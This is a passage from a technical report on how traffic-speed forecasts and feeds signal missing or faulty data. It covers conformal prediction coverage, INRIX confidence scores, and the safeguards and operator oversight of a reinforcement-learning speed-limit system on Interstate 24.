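range = forecast ± q, where q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of n calibration errors

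Here α is the miss rate the user accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 90% range from 19 past errors, α is 0.1 and (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 12 km/h and the model forecasts 80 km/h, the range is 68 to 92 km/h.

The 90% figure comes from ranking the new forecast's error by size with the 19 old ones. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In 18 of them, or 90%, it is no larger than the 18th smallest old error. This holds whether the model is good or bad and whatever distribution the errors follow, but a bad model gets wide ranges. With fewer than nine old errors, the formula requires an error larger than any in the list, so a 90% range would have to be infinitely wide.

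The assumption that the new case is the same kind as the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that every order of the 20 errors is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them. Traffic data break this assumption because errors may differ between last winter and this summer, and from one road to another.

A road that has never had a sensor provides no measurements to compare with forecasts, so its forecast range has to be calibrated on errors from roads with sensors, where the model had recent readings to work with. If errors follow a normal distribution and are 2.5 times as large on the unmeasured road, roughly as with GenCast, a range that contains the true speed 90% of the time on measured roads will contain it only about 49% of the time on the unmeasured one. Without measurements from that road, nobody would notice the misses.

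An authority can do better by hiding its sensors one at a time, forecasting each from the others and calibrating on the errors. The guarantee would then extend to an unmeasured road if the authority had chosen its sensor sites at random, which authorities hardly ever do. In Dallas–Fort Worth, detectors stand mostly on busy corridors where speeds are hard to forecast, so a range calibrated there might be too wide for quieter roads. Elsewhere it might be too narrow, particularly in the middle of a large region without sensors, because a hidden sensor still has working neighbours and a road there does not. Once exchangeability fails, the method gives no assurance against either error.

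### Coverage by place and after conditions change

Three recent papers report coverage in more detail than an overall average. Yang and colleagues report it for the worst region of each city. Vashishtha calculates it for individual freeway sensors that the model had not seen in training. Huang and Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, group forecasts by how long the sensor had sent no data when the model made each forecast. All the ranges in the table come from a fixed conformal calibration with a 90% target.

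| Data | Source | Overall coverage | Where or when coverage was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxi demand, April | Yang and colleagues | 89.8% | 71.9% in the worst region |
| Los Angeles freeway speeds | Vashishtha | 91.5% | 73% at the worst sensor |
| Los Angeles traffic (METR-LA) | Huang and Chang | 89.3% | 86.4% after more than an hour without readings |
| Air quality (AQI-36) | Huang and Chang | 91.8% | 57.5% after more than 12 missing readings |

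The New York figures also show how a fixed calibration becomes less reliable over time. Yang and colleagues calibrated the ranges on December data. Overall coverage slipped only from 91.0% in January to 89.8% in April, but coverage in the worst region fell from 78.4% to 71.9%. For bike demand in Chicago, coverage in the worst area fell from 86.2% to 71.0% over the same months. *Topology-Aware Conformal Prediction for Stream Networks* (2025), which tests ranges on flow counts from 12 sensors along a Californian freeway, warns that estimating the links between sensors directly from the calibration data often fails to maintain coverage when traffic changes over time.

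Vashishtha claims a coverage guarantee at "unseen" locations, but this seems to mean sensors that are new to the model, not roads without sensors, because the formula for each location includes that location's own readings. Vashishtha also concedes that the case for exchangeability rests on argument and experiments rather than a proof. The most useful result for a road authority comes from grouping the unseen sensors by distance to the nearest sensor used in training. Coverage in the worst group was 80%. Calibrating each group separately raised this to 86%, still below the target, by widening the range from 42.1 to 51.5, presumably in miles per hour. A range 50 mph wide can include both free-flowing traffic and a queue, so it would hardly help anyone choose a speed limit, even with perfect coverage.

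For METR-LA, coverage fell only slightly during long outages, from 89.3% to 86.4%, but the lower figure reflects only the forecasts that could be checked. The models issued about 1.6 million forecasts for sensors that had been silent for more than an hour, and only 7.6% of them had a true reading to check against. In those cases the sensor came back within the next hour, so they may not be typical of longer failures. Huang and Chang show that total coverage could be anywhere from about 7% (0.076 × 0.864), if every unchecked forecast missed, to about 99%, if every one was right. They also ran 30 stricter statistical tests on five traffic and air-quality data sets. Of these, 26 were inconclusive, and in the other four there was nothing to check.

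A range can adapt while the system is running. Yang and colleagues propose a method that checks after each hour whether the true demand was inside the range. After a miss, it lowers α for that region, for example from 0.10 to 0.09, so that the next range uses the 91st percentile of past errors instead of the 90th. After a hit, it raises α slightly and the range narrows. With this method, the worst taxi region in New York had 89.4% coverage in April. In Vashishtha's test on air pollution in Delhi, fixed ranges contained only 50% of true values in the last third of the test year. A rolling adaptive method raised this to 96%, but its ranges were on average almost 80% wider.

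Adaptation depends on true values arriving soon after each forecast. Roads without sensors have no such values, and when a detector fails, the values stop arriving just when the range should start to widen.

Forecast errors on neighbouring roads might fill part of this gap. Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues (2026), in *Teger*, found that errors at neighbouring sensors in Brussels remain correlated for roughly 40 minutes. Their software uses the latest errors at all sensors to correct the next forecast and its range, without retraining the model. If a detector fails while the model is badly underestimating congestion at its neighbours, the correction could also widen the range at the failed detector, but the researchers did not test this. Their main score evaluates the forecast of total traffic over all sensors, so it cannot show how well the method works at a single sensor.

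### Measuring data support directly

Error ranges may not react to missing data, so it makes sense to measure the data as well. The simplest measure is the distance along the road to the nearest working sensor. It needs no model and changes as soon as the system detects that a sensor has stopped reporting. Live detector data improved estimates in Dallas–Fort Worth only within about 3 miles, and coverage differed between Vashishtha's distance groups, which suggests that distance matters.

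The distance between a sensor and a place does not account for what lies between them, such as a slip road, a bottleneck or the tail of a queue. At km 1 in the earlier example, the estimate was off by 40 km/h even though there were working detectors only a kilometre away.

For probe data, the corresponding measure is the number of vehicles that have reported recently. If individual speeds on a stretch vary with a standard deviation of 15 km/h, the average of n independent reports has a standard error of 15/√n km/h. That is 15 km/h for one vehicle, 7.5 for four and 3 for twenty-five. The count therefore shows when an average depends on one or two drivers, but not whether those drivers are typical. In Manhattan, more than 15% of vehicles may report in commercial districts full of taxis, and fewer than 5% in residential areas, so twenty reports may mostly describe how taxis move. A count of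 zero is as ambiguous as a zero from a detector.

The reports must also be recent. Kosikova and colleagues pooled three months of trips, which raised the share of traffic in their data to as much as 20%. The pooled trips help establish typical Tuesday traffic, but they contain no information about a crash that happened five minutes ago.

To choose cameras for calibration, the researchers in the Manhattan study used a more refined measure that takes the network's layout into account. It estimates how strongly a change in traffic on a segment would later show up at the cameras. In a simplified model of traffic flow, the software follows a disturbance of size 1 from the segment and adds up the squares of its size at each camera over a number of time steps. Suppose a disturbance moves one segment downstream per step and keeps 80% of its size each time. A segment with a camera scores 1, a segment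 three steps upstream of the camera scores (0.8³)² = 0.26, and a segment from which no traffic reaches a camera scores 0.

A camera that helps estimate conditions on a segment in free traffic may be useless in a jam, when disturbances travel upstream. Kosikova and colleagues give each segment the higher of its scores for free traffic and congestion. They call this conservative, but for queue warnings it is lenient, and an authority would do better to use the congestion score or the lower of the two. The score also describes the planned camera layout, so it could serve as a live measure of data support only if the software recalculated it whenever a camera failed.

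None of these measures shows whether conditions resemble anything in the training data. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed one that does in *Predicting into Unknown Space?* (2021), which deals with environmental maps made from scattered field samples. Their dissimilarity index compares a new case with the training cases by its predictors, the variables that the model uses as inputs. The software first puts all predictors on the same scale and gives more weight to those that matter more to the model. Then:

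DI = d_min / d_mean

Here d_min is the distance from the new case to the nearest training case, and d_mean is the average distance between training cases. Distance is the difference in predictor values, so two roads at opposite ends of a country can be close together.

For example, a model might have two predictors, traffic volume and rainfall, and three training cases, which lie at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) after scaling and weighting. The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5, so their mean, d_mean, is 4. A busy hour with some rain lies at (3, 2). The nearest training case is 2 away, so its DI is 2/4 = 0.5. A dry hour at the start of the holidays, with far more traffic than any training case, lies at (9, 0). The nearest training case is 6 away, so its DI is 6/4 = 1.5.

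Meyer and Pebesma set a threshold for dissimilarity by also calculating the index for each training case, comparing it only with cases outside its own group. If each of the three cases forms its own group, this gives 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which here is 1. All cases up to the threshold belong to the model's area of applicability, where the error measured in testing should hold on average. The rainy hour is inside this area and the holiday hour is outside.

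The index would flag the first snow since training if one of the model's predictors registers snow. An accident that changes none of the predictors would not change the index. The effect of a failed detector depends on how the software fills the gap. Replacing a missing speed with zero would probably push the index far above the threshold, because zero is so far below normal speeds. If the software imputes 70 km/h instead, the index would stay low because the value resembles many training cases. Designers of a traffic model could avoid this problem by including a measure of live detector support, such as the one from Tu and colleagues, among the predictors. The index would then rise when support fell below any level in the training data.

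### Sensors that report wrong values

A detector that keeps reporting 105 km/h while a queue builds over it does more damage than one that stops reporting. Missing data can be detected, but nearly every measure described so far treats the false readings as good data. The table compares how the measures respond to three kinds of problem.

| Measure | Detector goes silent | Conditions unlike the training data | Detector stuck at a plausible speed |
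|---|---|---|---|
| Range learned in training | May widen if training included such gaps | Unreliable | No warning |
| Spread of an ensemble | Grows with time if the software adds variation | Unreliable | No warning; the readings reduce the spread |
| Fixed conformal range | Stays the same unless outages have their own calibration | Stays the same | No warning |
| Adaptive conformal range | Stops adapting | Widens after misses | No warning; the range may shrink |
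| Distance to nearest working sensor | Rises | No change | No warning |
| Number of recent probe vehicles | No change | No change | No warning, but probe speeds allow a comparison |
| Dissimilarity index | Depends on how the software fills the gap | Rises if the predictors reflect the change | No warning |

The adaptive range is especially unreliable when a detector is stuck on one value. If the detector reports 105 km/h every minute, the model will soon forecast 105, and the next reading will match. The software counts each match as a correct forecast and narrows the range, until the display shows free flow as nearly certain where traffic is at a standstill.

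Measures of how much traffic varies have the same weakness. The flow-forecasting model *RIPCN* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats fluctuating traffic as the direct cause of uncertainty. One of its formulas multiplies a road's travel time by 1 plus the ratio of the standard deviation of recent flow to its mean. A road with an average of 1,000 vehicles an hour and a standard deviation of 200 gets a factor of 1.2. If a detector is stuck at 1,000, the standard deviation is zero and the factor is 1, the same as for perfectly steady traffic.

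The Manhattan system always assigns a confidence of 1 to a segment with a camera, even though the counts come from image recognition on footage of only 352 by 240 pixels. If a camera missed half the vehicles in heavy rain, its segment would still have a confidence of 1, and the error would spread to the estimates for connected streets.

To find a faulty detector, the software has to compare its readings with an independent source, such as probe speeds or an estimate from neighbouring detectors. Conformal prediction can give a range for what the detector should report, based on data from times when all the equipment worked. If the neighbours and probes imply 20 to 45 km/h and the detector reports 105 km/h, one of these sources is wrong.

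The limit is hard to set. A healthy detector's readings fall outside a 90% range one time in ten, which means six false alarms an hour if it reports every minute. A 99.9% range reduces this to between one and two a day for each detector, but it is so wide that many faulty readings fit inside it. Waiting for several misses in a row also reduces false alarms, but delays the detection of real faults. Healthy detectors' readings differ most from their neighbours' at the tail of a queue, so a strict check could reject the first correct reading of a new jam.

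## Speed feeds that say whether a value was measured

An operator can also judge a speed by a label that shows where it came from. INRIX, whose trip data the Manhattan study used, sells road authorities a speed for each short stretch of road, or segment, and updates it every minute. It has attached such a label to its speeds for years.

### What the INRIX score shows

INRIX calculates three speeds for each segment: the current speed, the historical average for that day of the week and 15-minute period, and a reference speed for uncongested traffic, which is a single value for the whole day. INRIX's help pages define a score that shows which kind of speed the customer has received.

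| Score | Source of the speed | What the speed leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Measured, minute by minute | How many vehicles reported, and of what type |
| 20 | Historical profile | Anything unusual today |
| 10 | Reference speed | Anything unusual today, and the daily rush hour |

Suppose a lorry overturns at half past five on a road where traffic usually moves at 50 mph at that hour and 65 mph when the road is quiet. Vehicles in the queue are doing 5 mph. The feed should show roughly 5 mph if the score is 30, but it shows the usual 50 mph if the score is 20 and the quiet-road speed of 65 mph if the score is 10.

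A speed with a score of 30 may not be an independent measurement. *Evaluation of Opportunities and Challenges of Using INRIX Data* (Sharma, Ahsani and Rawat, 2017) lists highway agencies' own induction loops and radars among INRIX's sources. A control room that checks a suspicious loop against the INRIX speed might therefore be comparing the loop with itself. In 2020 INRIX described its source data as entirely GPS-based, so this may no longer happen in the United States, but an authority should ask whether its own sensors feed the INRIX data.

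Speeds with a score of 30 also come with a confidence value, the c-value, from 0 to 100. According to INRIX, it depends on how dense the current data are and how well they agree with recent observations and long-term expectations. Only the density is a form of data support. Scoring agreement has the same weakness as a strict check for faulty detectors, because the first correct reports of a new queue may get a low c-value. INRIX does not say how much weight agreement has, but if the weight is large, a control room should not discard speeds just because their c-value is low.

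The Oregon Department of Transportation's 2023 *Best Practices Handbook* describes the c-value as the probability that a reading represents actual conditions. This is a stronger claim than INRIX makes, and it would be true only if the c-value were well calibrated.

### Two meanings for one code

INRIX's *Big Data* (2020), a set of slides on the website of a planning agency in Southern California, defines the lower scores differently. In the slides, 20 means a blend of real-time and typical speed, and 10 means typical speed only. PTV Group's *Speed calculation process*, which documents how the traffic-management software Optima imports INRIX data, gives definitions close to those in the slides, while the Oregon handbook matches the help pages. Sharma and colleagues use both sets of definitions in the same report.

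| Document | Date | Score 20 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIX help pages | Undated | Historical profile | Reference speed |
| Sharma and colleagues, introduction | 2017 | Historical speed | Free-flow speed |
| Sharma and colleagues, evaluation | 2017 | Real-time data from several segments, or a mix of real-time and expected speeds | Mainly historical data |
| INRIX slides | 2020 | Blend of real-time and typical speed | Typical speed |
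| PTV Group | Sample data from 2023 | Real-time data from several segments, or a mix of real-time and expected speeds | Mainly historical data or reference speeds |
| ODOT | 2023 | Historical average | Reference speed |

The dates do not show which definition is right. Some of the wording on the help pages probably dates from about 2014, because they say INRIX was founded nearly a decade ago and the 2020 slides say it has existed for 15 years. But INRIX may have revised the definitions on the help pages since then.

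The difference matters when two control rooms manage neighbouring parts of the same motorway. Suppose traffic usually moves at 60 mph and a queue is moving at 20 mph. If a score of 20 means an equal blend, the feed shows 40 mph. An operator who thinks the score means historical data will ignore this speed, although it is partly based on measurements of the queue. If a score of 20 means historical data, the feed shows 60 mph, and an operator who thinks this speed is partly measured will conclude that traffic is flowing. The second mistake is more dangerous because the operator treats missing data as evidence that the road is clear.

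A score of 10 causes a similar problem during rush hour. If the feed shows the reference speed of 65 mph, an operator who expects a typical speed for that hour will think the evening is unusually quiet.

An authority could find out what a score of 20 means in its own feed from a few weeks of archived data, because the archive holds the current, average and reference speeds together. If the current speed equals the historical average in almost every minute with a score of 20, the score means historical data. Until someone has checked, it is safest to treat only a score of 30 as measured, which all the definitions support.

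### The Nebraska evaluation

Sharma and colleagues tested INRIX data for the Nebraska Department of Transportation. They selected 16 of the state's 65 permanent counting sites, where sensors record every passing vehicle. In November 2016 they parked a radar trailer at each site, usually for about two hours, and dropped the sensors whose speeds clearly differed from the radar's. They later published the speed differences between the sensor and the INRIX segment in 24 matched pairs, using data collected mostly between October 2016 and April 2017.

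They also looked at how often INRIX had real-time data, marked by a score of 30, across the state. On interstates, it was missing 21% to 28% of the time from 2013 to 2016. On other roads, it was missing 56% of the time in 2013 and 59% in 2014. Real-time data for these other roads came mostly between 6 am and 6 pm, and at night the feed relied mainly on values with a score of 10.

The number of trucks seems to explain much of the difference between roads. The table shows six of the sites the researchers selected. Its last column gives their "percentage of confidence", presumably the share of speeds with a score of 30.

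| Road | Vehicles per day | Heavy trucks per day | Share with score 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-6, Chase County | 570 | 188 | 7% |
| US-281, Howard County | 5,434 | 528 | 20% |
| I-180, Lincoln | 32,399 | 837 | 41% |
| US-81, Thayer County | 3,812 | 1,270 | 67% |
| NE-2, Otoe County | 11,569 | 2,872 | 83% |
| I-80, Deuel County | 7,297 | 4,426 | 95% |

I-180 carried more than eight times as much traffic as US-81 but had real-time data much less often. This fits Sharma and colleagues' remark that INRIX's data in Nebraska came mostly from trucks. An operator could not have guessed from a road's traffic volume how well the feed covered it.

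Even when INRIX speeds were measured, they differed from the sensors' speeds. At 23 of the 24 pairs, the median difference with a score of 30 was between 2.7 and 8.0 mph, and these medians averaged 6.1 mph. At the remaining pair, on US-281, it was 14.3 mph. INRIX speeds were generally lower. Part of the difference comes from how the speeds are averaged. A roadside sensor gives every passing vehicle the same weight, whereas an average over a stretch of road gives slow vehicles more weight because they spend longer on it. The gap between the two averages is roughly the variance of the speeds divided by their mean. With a mean of 70 mph and a standard deviation of 7 mph, the gap is 49/70, or 0.7 mph, far less than the 6.1 mph average. Trucks, which tend to travel more slowly than cars, probably account for more of the difference.

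The bias matters wherever software compares a speed with a threshold. Sharma and colleagues counted traffic below 45 mph as congested. On southbound I-180, INRIX reported about 45 mph for most of the day while the sensor showed about 60 mph, so the feed kept indicating congestion while traffic was flowing freely.

The score separated better data from worse. With a score of 30, the differences from the sensors followed a similar pattern at most sites, while with 10 or 20 they varied widely. But the report also cites a 2009 study which found that the scores were not a significant indicator of quality. A 2014 study it cites describes an incident of more than four hours during which INRIX speeds were 30 mph too high and carried a high confidence rating.

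Sharma and colleagues compared incident detection by INRIX and the sensors, using three weeks of data from each of 12 congested sites. They counted an event as detected by both sources if INRIX registered it within 20 minutes of the sensor. The published rates add up only if the column labelled as the sensors' events actually contains every event recorded by either source. On that reading, the sensors recorded 149 events and INRIX matched 39 of them, or 26%. INRIX recorded another 33 that the sensors did not.

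Not all of the 110 unmatched sensor events were queues that an operator needed to see. A sensor measures speed at one point, while INRIX averages it over a segment that can be more than a mile long, so a short queue may barely change the INRIX speed. On an empty road at night, one slow vehicle can pull a sensor's one-minute average below 45 mph. Sharma and colleagues consider three weeks too short for firm conclusions. Still, a feed that misses most of the events at a sensor is a poor basis for automatic queue warnings.

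When both sources detected an event, INRIX detected it five minutes later on average, though this figure excludes all longer delays by design. Kim and Coifman's earlier comparison on Interstate 71 found a lag of almost six minutes, which neither confidence measure seemed to reflect. INRIX also tended to repeat the same speed for three to five minutes. A speed with a score of 30 can therefore be five minutes out of date.

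In several of the published examples, the score dropped from 30 to 20 or 10 while the sensor was recording congestion, meaning the feed had substituted historical or typical values when operators most needed measured speeds. Sharma and colleagues advise against using such substitutes to detect incidents, and recommend roadside sensors where few vehicles report data.

These findings are almost ten years old, and the feed has changed. According to the Oregon handbook, INRIX added a large amount of passenger-car data in May 2019 and changed its algorithm in September 2020, with the greatest effect on roads that had little coverage. More cars should mean more real-time data and less bias towards the speed of trucks. New measurements are needed to show how far the Nebraska figures have improved. The feed is probably still least reliable on quiet roads at night.

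### Where the flag disappears

A flag can already be missing from the data that a provider returns. INRIX's technical documentation for its speed service, with a sample response from June 2026, lists the fields returned for a regional request. They include the current, average and reference speeds, but not the score or the c-value. PTV Group's sample response from the same service, dated August 2023, includes both. Customers can still limit a request to segments with real-time coverage, but if they request every type of coverage, the documented fields do not show which speeds are real-time.

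Another risk arises when other software imports the feed. PTV Group's Optima multiplies the c-value by the share of a street that a reading covers and stores the result as the reading's reliability. It stores the score in a separate field for additional information. A second program then combines all recent readings for a street into one speed, presumably by averaging them weighted by reliability. Suppose one reading is 90 km/h with a reliability of 85 and another is 30 km/h with a reliability of 17. The combined speed would be (85 × 90 + 17 × 30) / 102 = 80 km/h. If the slow reading is the first report from a new queue, its low c-value helps hide the queue. INRIX supplies c-values only for measured speeds, so the importing software also needs a rule for speeds that weren't measured.

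Averaging over time can mix measured and substituted speeds. INRIX describes an hourly speed in its analysis tool as the harmonic mean of all the one-minute speeds (their number divided by the sum of their reciprocals). The description does not mention the score. If a feed shows measured speeds of 20 mph for 20 minutes, then loses its real-time data and shows the reference speed of 60 mph for the next 40 minutes, the hourly mean is 60 / (20/20 + 40/60) = 36 mph. This looks like a moderate slowdown, although two thirds of the values contain no information about that hour.

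The same tool reports a bottleneck when speed falls to 65% of the reference speed and causes enough delay, and clears it once speed rises above 75%. If the feed runs out of data and substitutes the reference speed, the reported speed becomes 100% of the reference, and the tool will clear the bottleneck unless it excludes substituted values.

An average confidence score doesn't show how many speeds were measured. *ole performance feed*, a site with daily and monthly measures based on INRIX data, includes such an average. If it is calculated from the scores of individual speeds, an average of 20 could mean that every speed scored 20, or that half were measured and half were reference speeds.

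The share of measured values is easier to interpret. In the example it is 20 out of 60, or 33%. PeMS, California's archive of freeway detector data, gives the percentage of data that was observed. This percentage doesn't show how the gaps are distributed. On a four-lane road, 25% could mean that one lane had data for the whole hour or that all four had data for only the first 15 minutes. A queue that formed at the end of the hour could be detected only in the one-lane case.

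A speed marked "observed" can also be wrong. *Deliver a Set of Tools for Resolving Bad Inductive Loops* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2010) describes how errors can enter at any point as data travel from the loop to a roadside cabinet, over a telephone or wireless link to the district's control centre, and on to PeMS. Tests on the archived data check for signs of a fault, such as a constant value or too many readings with occupancy above 70%, but averaging over time and space makes faults harder to detect. Lost data packets also make it harder to tell a bad loop from a bad connection. The team therefore built a prototype that compares a loop's signal in the cabinet with vehicles tracked by a camera on a mobile pole.

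Some archives leave gaps in the data empty. According to the Oregon handbook, INRIX's commercial feed may contain imputed speeds, but a free federal data set partly supplied by the same company gives a speed only if vehicles reported during that five-minute interval, and it indicates how many did. The suppliers have committed to provide speeds for at least 80% of intervals each month on interstates, but only 30% on other major roads. The data set is useful for analysts, but the data arrive about ten days late, so a control room cannot use them. The export tool can also remove empty records, but ODOT advises users to leave that option off. Turning it on would make the gaps much easier to overlook.

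When one control centre sends data to another, they need a common format for the flag. DATEX II, the European standard for exchanging traffic data, has data-quality fields for this purpose. These fields help only if the sender fills them in and the receiver's software stores them and passes them on. If a field is empty, the receiver should treat the quality as unknown, because the sender's software may not produce warnings at all.

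Operators may miss the flag even when it is available on their screen. TomTom's *Segment information*, which documents a traffic map from another supplier of speed data, lists a confidence level for each segment, based on the volume and quality of the real-time data. But the colours on the map depend only on speed, either in km/h or relative to free flow. Two segments at 95% of free-flow speed get the same colour even if confidence is high for one and low for the other. To notice the difference, an operator has to look up the details of a segment that seems to have no problem.

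## An AI system that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Nashville

On Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, software sets the speed limits, so a gap in the data can affect drivers before any operator notices it. The Tennessee Department of Transportation introduced variable speed limits there in June 2023, using an algorithm with fixed rules. On 8 March 2024 it switched to a policy trained in a traffic simulator. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* as the first of its type on a real road. They also built it, so the most detailed tests come from its developers.

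The signs hang from 67 gantries (structures across the road), about half a mile apart on a 17-mile stretch. Thirty-four gantries serve westbound traffic towards Nashville and 33 serve eastbound. Each gantry has its own controller, which chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph every 30 seconds. Together the controllers make about 193,000 decisions a day.

### From radar readings to a speed limit

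The data come from 60 roadside radar units about 0.3 miles apart. Most of them measure every lane in both directions. The units can measure individual vehicles, but the department has set them to report 30-second averages for each lane, to match older sensors elsewhere in the state. The software then averages these values over 90 seconds, giving more weight to readings based on more vehicles. This reduces noise but delays the response to a sudden queue.

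Suppose 20 vehicles pass a radar at 60 mph in each of two 30-second periods. Then a crash ahead slows traffic, and only five vehicles pass in the next period, at 15 mph. The simple average of the three periods is 45 mph. The paper doesn't specify whether the weighting by vehicle count applies across periods as well as lanes. If it does, the average is 55 mph, because the slow period has fewer vehicles and so counts for less.

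The control algorithm first interpolates missing values. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the method, the longest gap it may fill, or any mark that distinguishes interpolated values from measured ones. They have published the deployed code with recorded inputs and outputs from one morning peak, so an authority considering the system could check how it treats missing values.

Each controller then receives five numbers:

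- the speed and occupancy at its own assigned radar, which is usually just downstream of the gantry
- the speed and occupancy at the radar assigned to the next gantry upstream
- the limit that the next controller downstream intends to post.

The controllers decide in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each can adjust its limit to the one ahead. None of the five numbers indicates how old a reading is or whether a radar measured it. The policy therefore treats an interpolated speed of 45 mph the same as a measured one.

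### How the policy learned to choose limits

The policy is the result of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward for each controller:

reward = 0.2 r₁ + 0.3 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first term, r₁, is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the controller posts anything other than 30 mph. Otherwise it is zero. The second term rewards limits that fall towards a queue in steps of 10 mph and penalises larger steps. The third rises with traffic speed, from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph:

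r₃ = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

In slow traffic, a controller loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for posting the wrong limit, while the third term can add at most 0.5. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to post 30 mph when the speed reading is 35 mph or below, but this incentive disappears at 36 mph. This sharp threshold makes interpolation risky at the tail of a queue. If traffic is moving at 25 mph on one side of a failed radar and 65 mph on the other, the interpolated speed is 45 mph, so the 2-point penalty does not apply even if vehicles at the failed radar are also moving at 25 mph.

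The policy was trained on a simulated seven-mile stretch of Interstate 24 with eight controllers and a busy slip road. Traffic built up for an hour and then eased for an hour, and only 5% of drivers obeyed the limits. A simulated sensor right beside each gantry supplied 60-second averages, instead of the 90-second averages used on the real road. The descriptions of the training mention no missing or faulty readings, so the policy was probably trained without any.

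The developers test each new software version on live data for about a month before release. Live data contain real gaps, so these trials may reveal some problems, but the paper reports no results by type of sensor fault. In the department's own evaluation, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, Castro and Barbour (2025) describe the wider system as now learning from real-world data, but Zhang and colleagues describe only the transfer of a policy trained in simulation.

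### What the safeguards check

Four rules restrict the limits that the policy can post.

| Rule | Effect | Traffic data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Rules out any limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream | None directly |
| Speed matching | May replace a limit of 30 mph, or one of 70 mph in dense traffic, with the traffic speed rounded up to the next ten | The same speed and occupancy readings as the policy |
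| Maximum limit | Lowers any limit above the maximum for that stretch | None |
| Isolated high limit | Lowers a limit that is above those on both sides to the higher of the two | None directly |

The mask follows from a US standard for signs that bring drivers down to a lower speed. It allows a sequence of 70, 60 and 50 mph but not 70, 50 and 30. The last rule changes 30, 60 and 50 to 30, 50 and 50, so that drivers do not speed up for half a mile and then brake again. The department's traffic-management software, SmartWay, also checks the limits against the constraints before posting them.

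These are sensible rules for drivers, but none of them compares a reading with an independent source. Only speed matching compares the limit with traffic, and it uses the reading that may be wrong. It can even replace a correct limit with a worse one. Suppose the queue in the example above has reached the failed radar, the gantry downstream shows 30 mph, and the policy also chooses 30. Speed matching rounds the interpolated 45 mph up to 50, the mask's 10 mph step caps this at 40, and the sign shows 40 mph to drivers approaching vehicles doing 25.

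The effect of a false reading depends on where it occurs. In the middle of a long queue, the rules can compensate for a radar stuck at 65 mph. The gantries on both sides show 30, so the mask allows at most 40, and the rule against isolated high limits lowers this to 30.

On a free-flowing road, the mask spreads a radar's error to other gantries. If one radar wrongly reports 20 mph, its gantry will probably show a limit of 30 mph. Speed matching doesn't correct this, because it uses the same wrong reading. The next three gantries upstream can then show at most 40, 50 and 60 mph, so drivers see reduced limits for about two miles because of one faulty radar.

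The rules don't protect drivers when a crash happens where several radars have failed. The working radars on either side still measure 65 mph, the software interpolates 65 mph between them, and all the gantries show 70, which satisfies every rule. The system can react only when the queue reaches a working radar. If the queue grows at 15 km/h, a typical speed for a disturbance in congested traffic, it takes about two minutes to cover the 0.3 miles between radars, so each additional failed radar delays the reaction by about two minutes.

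### What the 98% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controls the signs up to 98% of the time, and safeguards override it the rest of the time. This percentage excludes gantries with a maximum limit below 70 mph. The table shows the average daily share of limits that the policy set without correction between March and September 2024.

| Direction and time | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
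|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving these gantries out is defensible because the corrections there are harmless. The policy assumes the same maximum everywhere, so the system has to correct it at a 55 mph gantry whenever traffic is light. The paper reports six such gantries in each direction, while an earlier conference paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reports six westbound and four eastbound. Four fits the eastbound results better.

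The peak-hour figures are more informative because the right limit is 70 mph for much of the day. In the eastbound peak, speed matching overrode 11.7% of the policy's choices even at gantries with a 70 mph maximum. None of these figures shows the mask's effect, because the researchers count the masked choice as the policy's own.

The 98% also includes limits based on false readings, as long as they satisfy the rules, so it does not measure how often the limits suited the traffic. *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, Gigax's announcement of the system's first anniversary, describes the figure as "98% effectiveness" and does not mention the excluded gantries.

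### What operators see and can change

Operators monitor the road, record incidents in SmartWay and enter lane closures. They can also lower the maximum speed limit, for example during roadworks. A maximum can only reduce the posted limit, so operators can't use it to correct a 30 mph limit posted in error. The published accounts describe no way to raise a single limit, though SmartWay may well have one. They also describe no display that shows which gantries depend on interpolated data.

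Castro and Barbour report interviews with control-room staff in April 2024, about a month after the learned policy went live. The four people who responded said that the system made their work more efficient, that they learned of incidents sooner and that it usually suggested the response they expected. From this last answer, Castro and Barbour infer that staff seldom changed or ignored the system's suggestions. They had decided in advance to count both as signs of success, so an operator who rejected a bad suggestion would have made the system look worse. The suggestions came from the wider system, which also handles lane signs and is meant to recommend diversions, but the same measures would be a poor test of whether operators can catch a faulty speed limit.

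When speed limits drop at an unusual time or place, some operators check nearby cameras for an incident, according to Zhang and colleagues. The system's designers may not have planned this use. Castro and Barbour report that the control room now logs 7% more of the crashes that occur and detects them 7% faster. They think a likely reason is that congestion and limit changes are easier to see.

An operator can use the camera to check whether a drop in the limit is an artefact, because the camera does not depend on the radar. Free-flowing traffic under a 30 mph sign probably means that a sensor is faulty. But by the time the operator checks, the sign has already slowed some drivers. If enough drivers obey it, both the radar and the camera will show slower traffic, and the false limit will seem partly justified. The designers expected low compliance, which would make this effect weak.

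When interpolation hides a queue, the problem is bigger if operators rely on limit changes to find incidents. The signs stay at 70 mph, so drivers get no warning, and operators watching other parts of the road have no prompt to check the camera.

Castro and Barbour report that the system now activates after 30 seconds, down from three minutes. This warns drivers of a real queue earlier, but a sensor fault that lasts only a minute or two may now change the signs, which it would not have done under the old setting.

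### Testing the warnings

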